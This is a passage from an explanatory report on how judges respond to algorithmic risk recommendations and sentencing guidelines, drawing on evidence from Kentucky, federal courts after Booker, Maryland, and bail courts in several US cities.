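The judge now chooses release, although the defendant is as dangerous as before. Before the recommendation, this judge would have released people without money bail only if their chance of misconduct was below 12.5%. With it, the limit rises to 25%. The judge has no recommendation to cite for high-risk defendants, so those decisions don't change.

The model fits the pattern in Kentucky, and Albright gives examples of judges and prosecutors acting as if blame mattered. Judges in New York told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed people, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

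But other explanations fit the same pattern. Perhaps judges found it awkward to give a reason for money bail, even a short one. In the example, if that awkwardness adds 0.30 to the judge's burden from setting money bail, bringing it to 0.80, the judge prefers release at 0.72 even with no reduction in blame. Judges may also have felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes. Albright's data show what judges decided, but not which of these motives led them to it.

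The blame explanation does not easily account for the later fading, because judges could still have pointed to the legislature's recommendation in 2016. They may have found that it protected them less than they had hoped, or they may have become so used to saying "flight risk" that giving a reason no longer discouraged them.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a related theory in which going against advice increases the blame for a mistake, whereas in Albright's model following advice reduces it. Suppose that jailing someone who would have behaved counts as a loss of 1 and releasing someone who misbehaves counts as a loss of 4. A judge who wants to keep total losses down should jail only people whose risk of misbehaving is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The table shows how this threshold changes if the judge bears an extra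 loss of 4 for a mistaken release against the algorithm's advice and an extra loss of 1 for a mistaken detention against it.

| Algorithm's advice | Judge jails anyone whose risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Jail | 1 ÷ 9 = 11% |
| Release | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |

Each mistake does the same harm to society as before, so 20% is still the right limit for release. If the algorithm recommends jail, but the judge considers that recommendation and everything learned in court and puts the defendant's risk at 15%, the judge should release the defendant. Instead, the judge jails them, leaving the judge's own information unused, because acting on it has become too risky for the judge.

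Needless detentions are seldom visible, so this theory implies that harsh recommendations should usually influence judges more than lenient ones in bail cases. Esthappan's interviews also suggested this. Albright's version concerns the blame for mistaken releases, so it more easily explains why a lenient recommendation worked in Kentucky.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers should give a recommendation less often when judges have a lot to lose by departing from it, and should have the algorithm return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. In their model, withholding a recommendation leaves the judge free to use private information in the cases where it is most valuable. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so a judge who released one was not going against official advice. Judges may still have treated the high-risk label as advice, since McLaughlin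 and Spiess note that people can read a recommendation into a high score. Their paper does not test this theory on real decisions.

Whether stronger recommendations improve decisions also depends on how judges were deciding before. If judges had been ignoring the harm of needless detention because nobody blamed them for it, a recommendation that reduced their fear of being blamed for releasing defendants could have moved their decisions closer to the public interest. Albright similarly describes recommendations as a way to align judges' incentives with policy. The same mechanism would make a badly chosen cut-off more harmful.

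Outside the courts, officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement also use a risk tool to decide whether to detain people. David Hausman studied their decisions in a 2024 working paper, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. According to Albright's summary, release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from the tool. This suggests that removing a lenient recommendation can matter as much as adding one. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated as they can in Kentucky.

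### Release without a judge

Kentucky later went further for some minor charges, letting defendants leave jail before a judge had considered their case. By early 2017, according to the law firm Adams Attorneys, the state's Administrative Release Program covered people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors or lesser violations. A pretrial officer calculated a PSA score from 2 to 12. Defendants who scored 7 or lower were eligible for automatic release on their own recognizance, meaning a promise to return, unless one of several exclusions applied. The cutoff took in all low-risk scores (2 to 5) and some moderate-risk ones.

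The 12-point scale appears to be the sum of the PSA's scores for missing court and new arrest. If so, the 21-year-old shoplifter, who scored 4 and 5, would have had a total of 9 and had to wait for a judge. At 23, his total would have been 8, still too high for release without a judge.

This program was the closest Kentucky came to a binding rule, but it could only require release, not detention. Defendants with low scores could be released under the program, while those above the cut-off went to a judge, who could still release them. The program therefore could not impose money bail where a judge would not have, whereas a fully binding rule in Dane County would have done so.

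Automatic release doesn't need a judge's approval, so judges also can't set the default aside for fear of blame or gradually return to their old habits. But nobody can act on a warning sign that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness, unless one of the exclusions covers it.

Mistaken releases are easier to study under such a program than when judges choose whom to release. Because everyone eligible who scores below the cut-off is released, researchers can see how all of them behave. This removes the problem of selective labels for that group, but not for people above the cut-off.

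Police still have some control over who qualifies. Albright notes that Kentucky police can file charges without a prosecutor's review before the bail decision. An officer who wants a judge to see a particular defendant could therefore choose a charge the program does not cover.

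## The federal sentencing guidelines: from mandatory to advisory

Kentucky's legislature gave a recommendation more legal force without changing the formula behind it. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court instead made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory after they had bound judges for almost two decades. The method of calculation stayed largely the same.

The guidelines convert facts about a crime and a criminal record into a recommended range of months in prison. They don't estimate anyone's chance of reoffending, so they are not a risk assessment instrument. But they do give judges a calculated recommendation at sentencing. Researchers can compare what judges did with that recommendation when the guidelines were mandatory and after they became advisory, a comparison that no risk tool used at sentencing offers.

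### From a crime to a range of months

Congress ordered the guidelines in 1984 because sentences depended too much on the judge. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites a 1974 study in which one judge would have given three years to a defendant whom another would have given twenty. A new body, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, wrote rules that assign each crime an offense level from 1 to 43. Details such as the quantity of drugs raise or lower the level. Other rules sort defendants into six criminal history categories, from I for little or no record to VI for the longest. The judge then finds the range where the row and column meet in an official table. Three of its rows, in months, are:

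| Offense level | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 121–151 | 135–168 | 151–188 | 168–210 | 188–235 | 210–262 |
| 36 | 188–235 | 210–262 | 235–293 | 262–327 | 292–365 | 324–405 |
| 38 | 235–293 | 262–327 | 292–365 | 324–405 | 360–life | 360–life |

The defendant in the 2005 case, Freddie Booker, had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine in his duffel bag, and a jury convicted him of possessing at least 50 grams with intent to distribute it. That amount put him at offense level 32, and his long criminal record put him in category VI, so his guideline range was 210 to 262 months.

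At the sentencing hearing, the judge found that Booker had possessed another 566 grams of crack and had obstructed justice. The extra amount raised the offense level to 36 and the obstruction added two more levels, for a range of 360 months to life. The judge sentenced Booker to 30 years. On the jury's verdict alone, the guidelines would have allowed at most 21 years and 10 months.

### Why the Court made the guidelines advisory

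The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to a jury trial, and a jury may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. But the jury never heard about the 566 grams. The judge found that fact under the much lower standard of "more likely than not", and the guidelines then required a sentence almost 10 years longer.

The Court had already held in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) that a jury must find, or the defendant must admit, any fact other than a prior conviction that raises the maximum sentence. The government argued that the guidelines were different, partly because a commission had written them instead of a legislature. Five justices rejected this, since Booker faced the same extra years whoever had written the rule. They also rejected the argument that judges' power to depart from the range solved the problem. The law allowed departures only for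 circumstances that the Commission had not adequately considered, and most cases had none. In an ordinary drug case like Booker's, an appeals court would have reversed a judge who left the range.

A different group of five justices chose the remedy, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg was the only justice in both groups. They struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, along with one on appeals that depended on it. The dissenters on this point wanted to keep the guidelines binding and have juries find the facts that raised a sentence. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, thought Congress would not have wanted this, because juries would have to decide complicated questions about how a crime was carried out, often before a probation officer had written the report that describes it. He also thought bargaining between lawyers would have more influence over sentences.

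The U.S. Supreme Court noted that everyone agreed advisory guidelines would not violate the right to a jury trial. A judge may still consider the 566 grams, because finding them no longer legally binds the judge to a particular sentencing range.

Before *Booker*, the guidelines were a very strong presumptive default. A 2003 law had made them stronger by requiring appeals courts to review departures without deferring to the trial judge. Since *Booker*, judges have had a duty of mandatory consideration, which means they must consult the range but weigh it with the seriousness of the crime, deterrence, public safety, the defendant's need for training or treatment, and the need to avoid unjustified differences between similar defendants. Either side can appeal a sentence as unreasonable, whether it is inside or outside the range. These rules give the federal range more legal backing than Virginia's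 diversion recommendation, which a judge can decline without explanation or risk of reversal.

The same reasoning would restrict a binding risk score at sentencing. Suppose a state raised the maximum sentence for defendants with high scores, and the score depended partly on whether they had a job. Under the *Apprendi* rule, a jury would probably have to find that a defendant was unemployed, unless the defendant admitted it. The rule has an exception for past convictions, which might cover a score based only on them. A binding score that could only shorten sentences would not raise the jury problem, because the jury right restricts sentences above what the verdict supports.

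Three later decisions determined how free judges were in practice. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Court let appeals courts presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable. In *Gall v. United States*, later that year, it barred appeals courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and told them to defer to the trial judge. In *Kimbrough v. United States*, decided at the same time, it allowed judges to leave the range solely because they disagreed with the Commission's policy. Studies that treat 2005 as the only turning point therefore miss part of the change.

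### Fewer sentences within the range

In the Sentencing Commission's yearly statistics, roughly seven in ten sentences fell within the guideline range just before *Booker*, about six in ten soon afterward, and about half by the mid-2010s. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) describes an immediate and dramatic rise in departures after the decision.

These agreement rates are an imperfect measure of how often judges override the guidelines, because prosecutors request many of the lower sentences, often to reward a defendant who has helped them with another case. Agreement is also weak evidence that the guidelines influence judges, since the Commission based many of the ranges on past sentences.

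Still, the initial fall of about 10 points is informative because the guidelines' legal force changed while the table and the judges stayed the same. The fall was also fairly small, and most sentences stayed within the range after judges became free to leave it.

### Larger differences between judges

Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, judges in the same courthouse should see a similar mix of crimes and defendants, so lasting differences in their sentences must come from the judges or from how lawyers respond to them. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, compares this method to a vaccine trial.

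The binding guidelines had made judges' sentences somewhat more alike. Anderson, Kling and Stith, whose study Yang summarizes, estimated that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) before the guidelines to 11% (3.9 months) in the guidelines' first years. The difference shrank less in months than in percentage terms because average sentences grew longer over the same period.

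Yang linked over 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges and tested whether the increase in discretion reversed this. She compared the average judge in a courthouse with one who was one standard deviation harsher, which means harsher than roughly five out of six colleagues. Before *Booker*, a defendant assigned to the harsher judge served 2.6 months longer. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.3 months. If the average sentence was about 50 months, as figures in her later work imply, the difference rose from about 5% of a sentence to about 11%. In the published version, which has the same title, Yang (2014) used almost 400,000 defendants and again found that the differences doubled.

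Ryan Scott had found much the same among ten judges in Boston, according to Yang's summary. In cases without a mandatory minimum sentence, the gap between the court's lenient and harsh judges grew to more than two years. *Booker* gave all of these judges the same freedom, but some went below the range in about 16% of cases both before and after the decision, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%. Ten judges in one courthouse can't represent the country, but the split shows how an average can hide differences in the way judges respond.

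The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) also found growing differences between judges. It measured how far each judge's sentences were, on average, from the bottom of the recommended range. An 80-month sentence counts as −20% if the range began at 100 months. The spread between judges in the same city grew in 23 of 30 cities between the period after *Booker* and the period after *Gall*. The report adds that the growth slowed after 2011 but that the differences generally persisted.

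This measure takes the bottom of the range as given, although the judge helps to determine it. A judge who declined to find the extra 566 grams in a case like Booker's, and then sentenced at the bottom of the lower range, would be counted as showing no leniency. Yang's comparison of months in prison does not have this weakness.

Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less tied to the guidelines than judges who had worked under the binding version. The earlier judges apparently kept some of the habit of following the guidelines after the law stopped requiring it. If a court made a risk recommendation advisory after years of enforcing it, judges' decisions might likewise change little at first, and more as new judges arrived.

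Sentences can become more consistent without becoming better. A rule that gave 30 years to everyone with Booker's range would remove the differences between judges in those cases, even if 30 years was far too long. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges thought that advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the old binding ones. Judges have an obvious interest in their own discretion, but their answers still suggest that uniformity has drawbacks.

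### The dispute over racial disparity

The evidence on race is much less settled. In 2010 the Commission reported that the gap between the sentences of Black and white defendants in similar cases had grown from 5.5% to 23.3% since shortly before *Booker*. In an update, it lowered the second figure to 19.5% and called for new limits on judges' discretion. But by Yang's account, a reanalysis by Ulmer and colleagues (2011), *Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision*, found no significant change in disparities in sentence length. Starr and Rehavi found no increase either.

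The two sides disagree mainly because they define similar cases differently. The Commission compared defendants with the same recommended sentence. But that recommendation depends on the prosecutor's choice of charge, the plea bargain and the facts the judge accepts. If Black defendants do worse at those stages, the Commission's comparison leaves out that part of the disparity.

The distortion can also create a false trend. Suppose the guidelines at first recommend 50 months for Black men and 40 months for white men arrested for the same conduct, and judges follow the recommendations. The real gap is 10 months, but measured against the recommendations it is zero. A few years later, the guidelines recommend 45 months for Black men and still recommend 40 for white men. Judges now give Black men 45 months and white men 35. The real gap is still 10 months, but measured against the recommendations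 it has risen to 5. A study of the second kind would wrongly report that judges' new freedom had increased disparity.

Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, object that both the Commission and Ulmer and colleagues adjusted for factors that *Booker* had changed, including whether the judge departed from the range. Adjusting for departures removes part of the decision that the studies are supposed to measure. Fischman and Schanzenbach conclude that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparities under the current guidelines.

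Starr and Rehavi instead linked records from four federal agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentence, excluding immigration cases. They compared Black and white men who were arrested for the same offense and had similar criminal histories. The Commission had found a fourfold increase in the gap between 2003 and 2009. Starr and Rehavi estimated that the gap fell slightly over that period, though the drop could have been due to chance.

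To separate the effect of *Booker* from slower trends, they then looked for a sudden change right after the ruling. Departures from the guidelines jumped, but the racial gap did not, and it may have fallen a little. If judges had been waiting for the freedom to treat Black defendants more harshly, the gap should have jumped too.

This design handles slow trends well, but it has weaknesses that Starr and Rehavi acknowledge. *Booker* applied everywhere at once, so no federal courts remained under the old rule as a comparison group. Lower courts had also been unsure about the guidelines for months before the decision, because the Supreme Court had struck down similar rules from Washington State in June 2004. The design also can detect only immediate effects.

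Yang's *Free at Last?* (2015) estimates that after *Booker* Black defendants received 2 more months in prison relative to white defendants, about 4% of the average sentence. The disparities were larger among judges appointed after the ruling. Those judges were not on the bench in early 2005, so a study of the months around the decision could not have detected their influence. This may explain part of the difference between Yang's result and Starr and Rehavi's, though both are far below the Commission's estimate. Both studies are compatible with a modest increase that built up over several years, but also with no increase caused by judges.

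### Prosecutors and the rules that still bind judges

*Booker* left mandatory minimum sentences in place. Congress sets these by statute for certain crimes, and a judge generally can't go below them even if the guidelines would allow it. They are the closest thing to a binding rule in federal sentencing, and a prosecutor can often decide whether one applies by choosing the charge.

Starr and Rehavi found that prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring a charge carrying a mandatory minimum sentence against Black men as against white men with similar arrests and records. In cases from 2007 to 2009 that did not involve drugs, Black men received sentences about 10% longer, and the decision to bring a mandatory minimum charge explained between half and all of this difference. Starr and Rehavi don't claim to have proved discrimination, since the crimes may have differed in ways that arrest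 records miss. Their comparison also starts at the arrest, so it doesn't measure any bias in whom the police arrest.

Mandatory minimums can widen the racial gap even when a judge ignores race. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have ranges that start at 60 months, and a 60-month minimum applies to 50 of the Black defendants and 25 of the white ones. Under binding guidelines the judge gives everyone 60 months. After *Booker* the judge would like to give everyone 48, but can do so only for those without a minimum. The averages are then

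Black defendants: (50 × 60 + 50 × 48) ÷ 100 = 54 months

white defendants: (25 × 60 + 75 × 48) ÷ 100 = 51 months

In a 2017 report, the Commission again linked greater judicial discretion to greater racial disparity. Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) objects that a gap between two groups' sentences, 3 months in one example, can appear even when the judge treats both groups alike and every change is a reduction. Justice Roundtable campaigns for sentencing reform and so has a stake in the dispute, but academic researchers had already made the same point.

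Prosecutors may also respond to the change in the law. Yang found that after *Booker* they charged more Black defendants with mandatory minimums that constrained the sentence. Starr and Rehavi saw a similar rise immediately after the ruling, though it appeared to be short-lived. Yang also found that prosecutors seemed to choose these charges according to which judge had the case, sometimes replacing the original indictment. Some of the differences between judges in her data may therefore reflect prosecutors' charging decisions.

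Criminologists have long argued that limiting judges' discretion shifts it to prosecutors instead of removing it. The federal evidence fits this argument. The argument also applies to risk scores, because a person gains more from controlling what goes into a recommendation when the recommendation is stronger.

### Maryland's calculation mistakes

Federal judges who stayed within the range after 2005 may have agreed with it, followed an old habit or wanted to avoid an appeal. It is hard to tell from the federal data whether the range itself influenced them. Maryland provides a cleaner test because its guidelines were never binding. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, lists Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania among eight states whose guidelines are only a suggested starting point.

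*Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) used mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence to test whether the recommendation itself affects the sentence a judge gives. Suppose two men commit the same robbery and have the same record, and the correct recommendation for both is 3 to 5 years. Whoever fills in the second man's worksheet adds up the points wrongly, so the judge sees 4 to 6 years. If men with mistakes like this receive longer sentences, the seriousness of their crimes can't explain the difference, because the mistake changed only the recommendation.

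An earlier working paper on the same research reported that about one worksheet in ten contained a mistake. In drug cases, the recommendation itself accounted for roughly half of the overall relationship between recommendations and sentences. For example, if defendants with recommendations 10 months longer typically received sentences 6 months longer, about 3 of those months came from the recommendation and the rest from facts the judge would have considered anyway. In violent cases, judges responded about as much as in drug cases to recommendations that were too high, and more to those that were too low. The researchers found no effect in property cases. They suggest that judges see so many thefts and burglaries that they already know the usual sentence well and don't need the worksheet.

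This is strong evidence that advice itself influences judges. Maryland judges could ignore the recommendations, and the errors in them contained no information about the defendants, yet those errors still changed sentences in real cases. Neither legal duty nor judges' agreement with a well-designed rule can explain that effect.

The argument depends on the mistakes being accidental. The pretrial officers in Virginia changed answers in borderline cases, and people filling out worksheets in Maryland could have done something similar. If someone inflated a worksheet because the defendant seemed especially dangerous, the judge might have imposed a longer sentence because of the same danger, not because of the worksheet. The absence of any effect in property cases is some reassurance, since deliberate inflation would probably have shown up there too.

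The influence may reflect anchoring, which other researchers have studied in experiments, or reasonable trust, but the defendant serves the extra months in either case. Trust may be reasonable because a worksheet that is right nine times out of ten is worth relying on, and a judge who has not redone the calculation can't tell that this one is wrong.

### How far the lesson carries to risk scores

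The guidelines give a judge a sentencing range, such as 210 to 262 months, that the judge can adopt directly. Judges have to translate a risk score into months themselves, and they may do so in different ways. The federal and Maryland evidence therefore applies better to tools that attach a recommended action to the score, as Kentucky's law did, than to tools that give only a prediction.

The guidelines also deal mostly with blame and past sentencing practice, which are central to a sentencing judge's job. Criminal history can also serve as a predictor, but judges have always treated a long record as a reason for more punishment. Judges may therefore accept a guideline range but resist a risk recommendation that conflicts with their view of blame, as Virginia's judges did with young defendants.

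Maryland's results for property cases suggest that either kind of advice should influence judges most when they face an unfamiliar crime, since a judge who handles the same type of case every week has less need of a recommendation. No one has shown that this holds for risk scores, and a judge who is familiar with burglary may still misjudge which burglars will reoffend.

Mistakes are also easier to catch under the guidelines. The rules and the table are public, so Booker's lawyer could check the offense level, look up the range and dispute the 566 grams in court. A lawyer can do much the same with the PSA, whose points are public too. If a commercial tool's formula is secret, the lawyer may be able to correct a wrong conviction date but can't redo the calculation, so an error like those in Maryland could lengthen a sentence without anyone noticing.

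## A large American city's bail courts: are judges' overrides better than the algorithm?

A judge who can depart from a recommendation may correct its mistakes or add new ones. Bail decisions make it easier to find out which happens more often, because the law gives bail judges the narrow aim of releasing most people while preventing missed hearings and new arrests. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests this in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city and finds that overrides by most judges made decisions worse.

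The city was one of the first places in the country to introduce a pretrial tool. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest and release for everyone else, usually with check-ins by phone or in person. Judges could override its recommendation for any reason.

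The judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report. It contained the scores, the facts used to calculate them, the recommendation, and facts the tool ignored, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant had a telephone. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes and almost never with a prosecutor present. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judge had known, which is rare in research on courts.

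Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. The table applies the study's percentages to 100 typical defendants.

| | Released | Detained |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 74 | 10 |
| Tool recommended detention | 9 | 7 |

If the judges had followed every one of the algorithm's recommendations, they would have detained almost the same number of people, but more than half of those detained would have been different people.

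### Comparing judges and the tool at the same release rate

A judge may override a tool because the judge wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did, or because the judge disagrees with the tool's predictions about which defendants are risky. Only the second kind of override tests the judge's own predictions. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues asked how the tool would have done if its predictions had been used to release as many people as each judge did.

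Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or get arrested. The tool would instead have released the 80 people with the lowest scores, and 11 of those would have misbehaved. The cost of the judge's discretion is the difference between the two misconduct rates:

13 ÷ 80 − 11 ÷ 80 = 2.5 percentage points

A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking and disagreed only about how many people to release would have a difference of zero.

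The 80 people the tool would release include some whom the judge detained, so part of the tool's misconduct rate is unobserved because of selective labels. The researchers used other judges' decisions to estimate it. Defendants' judges depended on the court's shift schedule, so assignment was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. If one judge released nearly everyone with a low score, that judge's cases show how low-scoring defendants behave when released, including those whom stricter judges would have detained.

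Where no judge released everyone in a group, Angelova and colleagues estimated the whole group's misconduct rate by extrapolation. Suppose 13% of those released misbehave under judges who release 80% of the group, and 13.5% do under judges who release 90%. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 14% at a release rate of 100%. The researchers repeated this for a series of cut-off scores, which gave them the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

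The results depend heavily on this step. When the researchers assumed only that somewhere between none and all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

### Nine in ten judges did worse

On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. An estimated 90% of judges (with a margin of error of about 12 points) did worse than the tool would have done at their own release rates, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% estimate in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

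They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This is the paper's least secure claim. Its margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, so the true share could be under half.

The comparison with chance rests on a surprising pair of numbers. Among the people whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or got arrested. The estimated rate for all defendants, had the judges released everyone, is only 14.7%. For both to be true, the detained people would have had to be safer than the released ones, with a misconduct rate of roughly

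(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 9%

The 14.7% estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. Judges may not have detained the safer defendants, but there is little sign that they detained the riskier ones. A possible explanation is that judges detain people mainly because the charge is serious, which can be a poor guide to whether someone will miss court or offend again before trial.

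The main measure would be unfair to judges if they cared more about preventing violence than about missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison counting only missed hearings, then only new arrests, then only new violent arrests, and the results were similar each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. They also split the cases by the defendant's race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group.

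Money bail also makes judges' predictions harder to assess, because the study counts defendants as released if they paid their bail and as detained if they could not. If a judge sets the same bail for two men with the same score and only one can pay, the study records one release and one detention, although the judge treated them identically. More than a third of released defendants had a money condition, so some apparent prediction errors reflect who had cash. The judges who did worse than the tool also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, and they did particularly badly when they set it. A law restricting money bail might remove part of the problem without otherwise limiting judges' discretion.

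The design also explains how these results can be consistent with those from Dane County, where the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judge. The Dane County comparison applied the county's strict cut-offs to the tool, while Angelova and colleagues matched the tool's release rate to each judge's. Every judge in their study saw the scores, so it can't show whether seeing them helped. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a separate question from whether a tool predicts better than judges, because a more accurate tool can still fail to improve judges' decisions when they use it as advice.

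### What the better judges knew

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them, so Angelova and colleagues sorted them into a group that probably did worse than the tool and a group with a better chance of beating it. The weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the tool's, and the stronger group's was 1.5 points below. The gap is not entirely due to luck, since a judge who was 1 point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

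The two groups of judges overrode the tool equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They did not differ clearly in experience, politics, race or gender. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, though the margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate.

Both groups also used the tool's own inputs in much the same way. The researchers modeled each group's habits from those inputs alone and calculated how the judges would have done if they had followed their habits consistently. The two models performed almost identically. But the stronger judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mostly from how they used information that the tool didn't have.

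Some of that information was in the written report. The weaker judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was much help in predicting risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, and people about whom a pretrial officer had noted a warning sign such as a threat to a victim, although both of those facts predicted misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay when deciding whether to set money bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race.

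The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while awaiting trial for something else. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not measurably fall, and judges had returned to their usual release rates by the fourth shift.

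The stronger judges may not have succeeded through prediction alone. Among defendants with the same score, they were 9 percentage points more likely than other judges to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, part of these judges' success came from changing behavior, and giving the tool more data would not reproduce that part.

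The judges who predicted better also tended to release white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk at more similar rates. About a third of judges had a smaller gap between these rates than the tool did.

### Pittsburgh judges who follow the tool and judges who don't

RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges by how often they followed release recommendations. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The decisions came from Pittsburgh Municipal Court between 2017 and 2019, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, and the court assigned cases to judges at random. The unnamed city that Angelova and colleagues studied is in the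 same part of the country, and the study periods overlap, so the two studies may share some cases.

The judges who most often followed the algorithm's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who least often followed them, but recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who agreed with the tool more often. Judges often departed from a recommendation because they gave more weight to a criminal record or a serious charge than the tool did. A judge's age, earlier occupation and home area helped predict agreement, but the data did not explain half of the variation.

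Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom follow the tool did so more often, more defendants could go free, racial disparities would shrink and public safety would not suffer. Random assignment supports a narrower claim about how outcomes differ between defendants assigned to judges who often follow the tool and those assigned to judges who seldom do. It doesn't show what would happen if judges who seldom follow the tool were ordered to follow it more often, which no court in the study tried.

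As in Kentucky, a judge who often agrees with release recommendations may simply be lenient. The study may therefore show that Pittsburgh could safely have released more people, but provide much less evidence about the tool's value.

The judges who most often agree with the algorithm still choose which of its recommendations to reject. Suppose the algorithm recommends release for 100 people. One judge releases 75 and holds the 25 whose files look most troubling, while a stricter judge releases 35. A binding rule that made the stricter judge release all 100 would free the 25 whom even the first judge held, and the first judge's record contains no evidence of how those 25 would behave if released.

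### New York City and the meaning of agreement

New York City's pretrial tool predicts only whether a person will return to court. For most people it recommends release on a simple promise to return, without supervision or bail, so agreeing with the tool often means being lenient. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments, the first court appearances after arrest, from 2021 to 2023.

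| Most serious charge | Tool recommended simple release | Judge agreed with a recommendation for it | Judge agreed with a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In violent felony cases where the tool recommended simple release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. When they overrode the recommendation without doing either, they usually ordered supervised release.

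Judges in the Bronx granted simple release to 72% of people charged with nonviolent felonies for whom the tool recommended it, compared with around 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges were also the most likely to grant simple release when the tool advised against it. They were more lenient in nonviolent cases generally, so the tool may have played no part in their high release rate. Goh and colleagues warn that they can't tell from their data whether judges considered the recommendations at all.

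Among people charged with violent felonies, the tool recommended simple release for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Judges followed that recommendation for 43% of the white defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 26% of the Black defendants. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for other differences, including criminal history and housing, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to 9. They attribute much of the original gap to judges giving extra weight to old warrants, convictions and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted, and say the remaining gap does not prove deliberate bias.

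New York law allows judges to set bail to secure a person's return to court, but not to protect the public. By that standard alone, many of these overrides look like mistakes. People charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return, yet judges followed only 11% of the recommendations for simple release in violent felony cases involving firearms or other weapons. The judges were probably thinking about danger or public criticism. But the law also requires judges to consider certain factors, which since 2022 have included a history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge could therefore override the tool because of these factors without misjudging anyone's chance of returning.

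### The rules judges already follow

Judges who ignore a public formula may still follow private rules of their own. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the rules used by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They used 22,361 bail decisions from 2020 to 2025 and fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate's decisions. Each tree predicts a decision from the answers to a sequence of up to five simple questions, such as whether the defendant has a pending case.

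For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree matched at least 85% of the decisions, after the researchers set aside cases that no good tree could explain. This is a modest result, because the magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting refusal would be right about that often.

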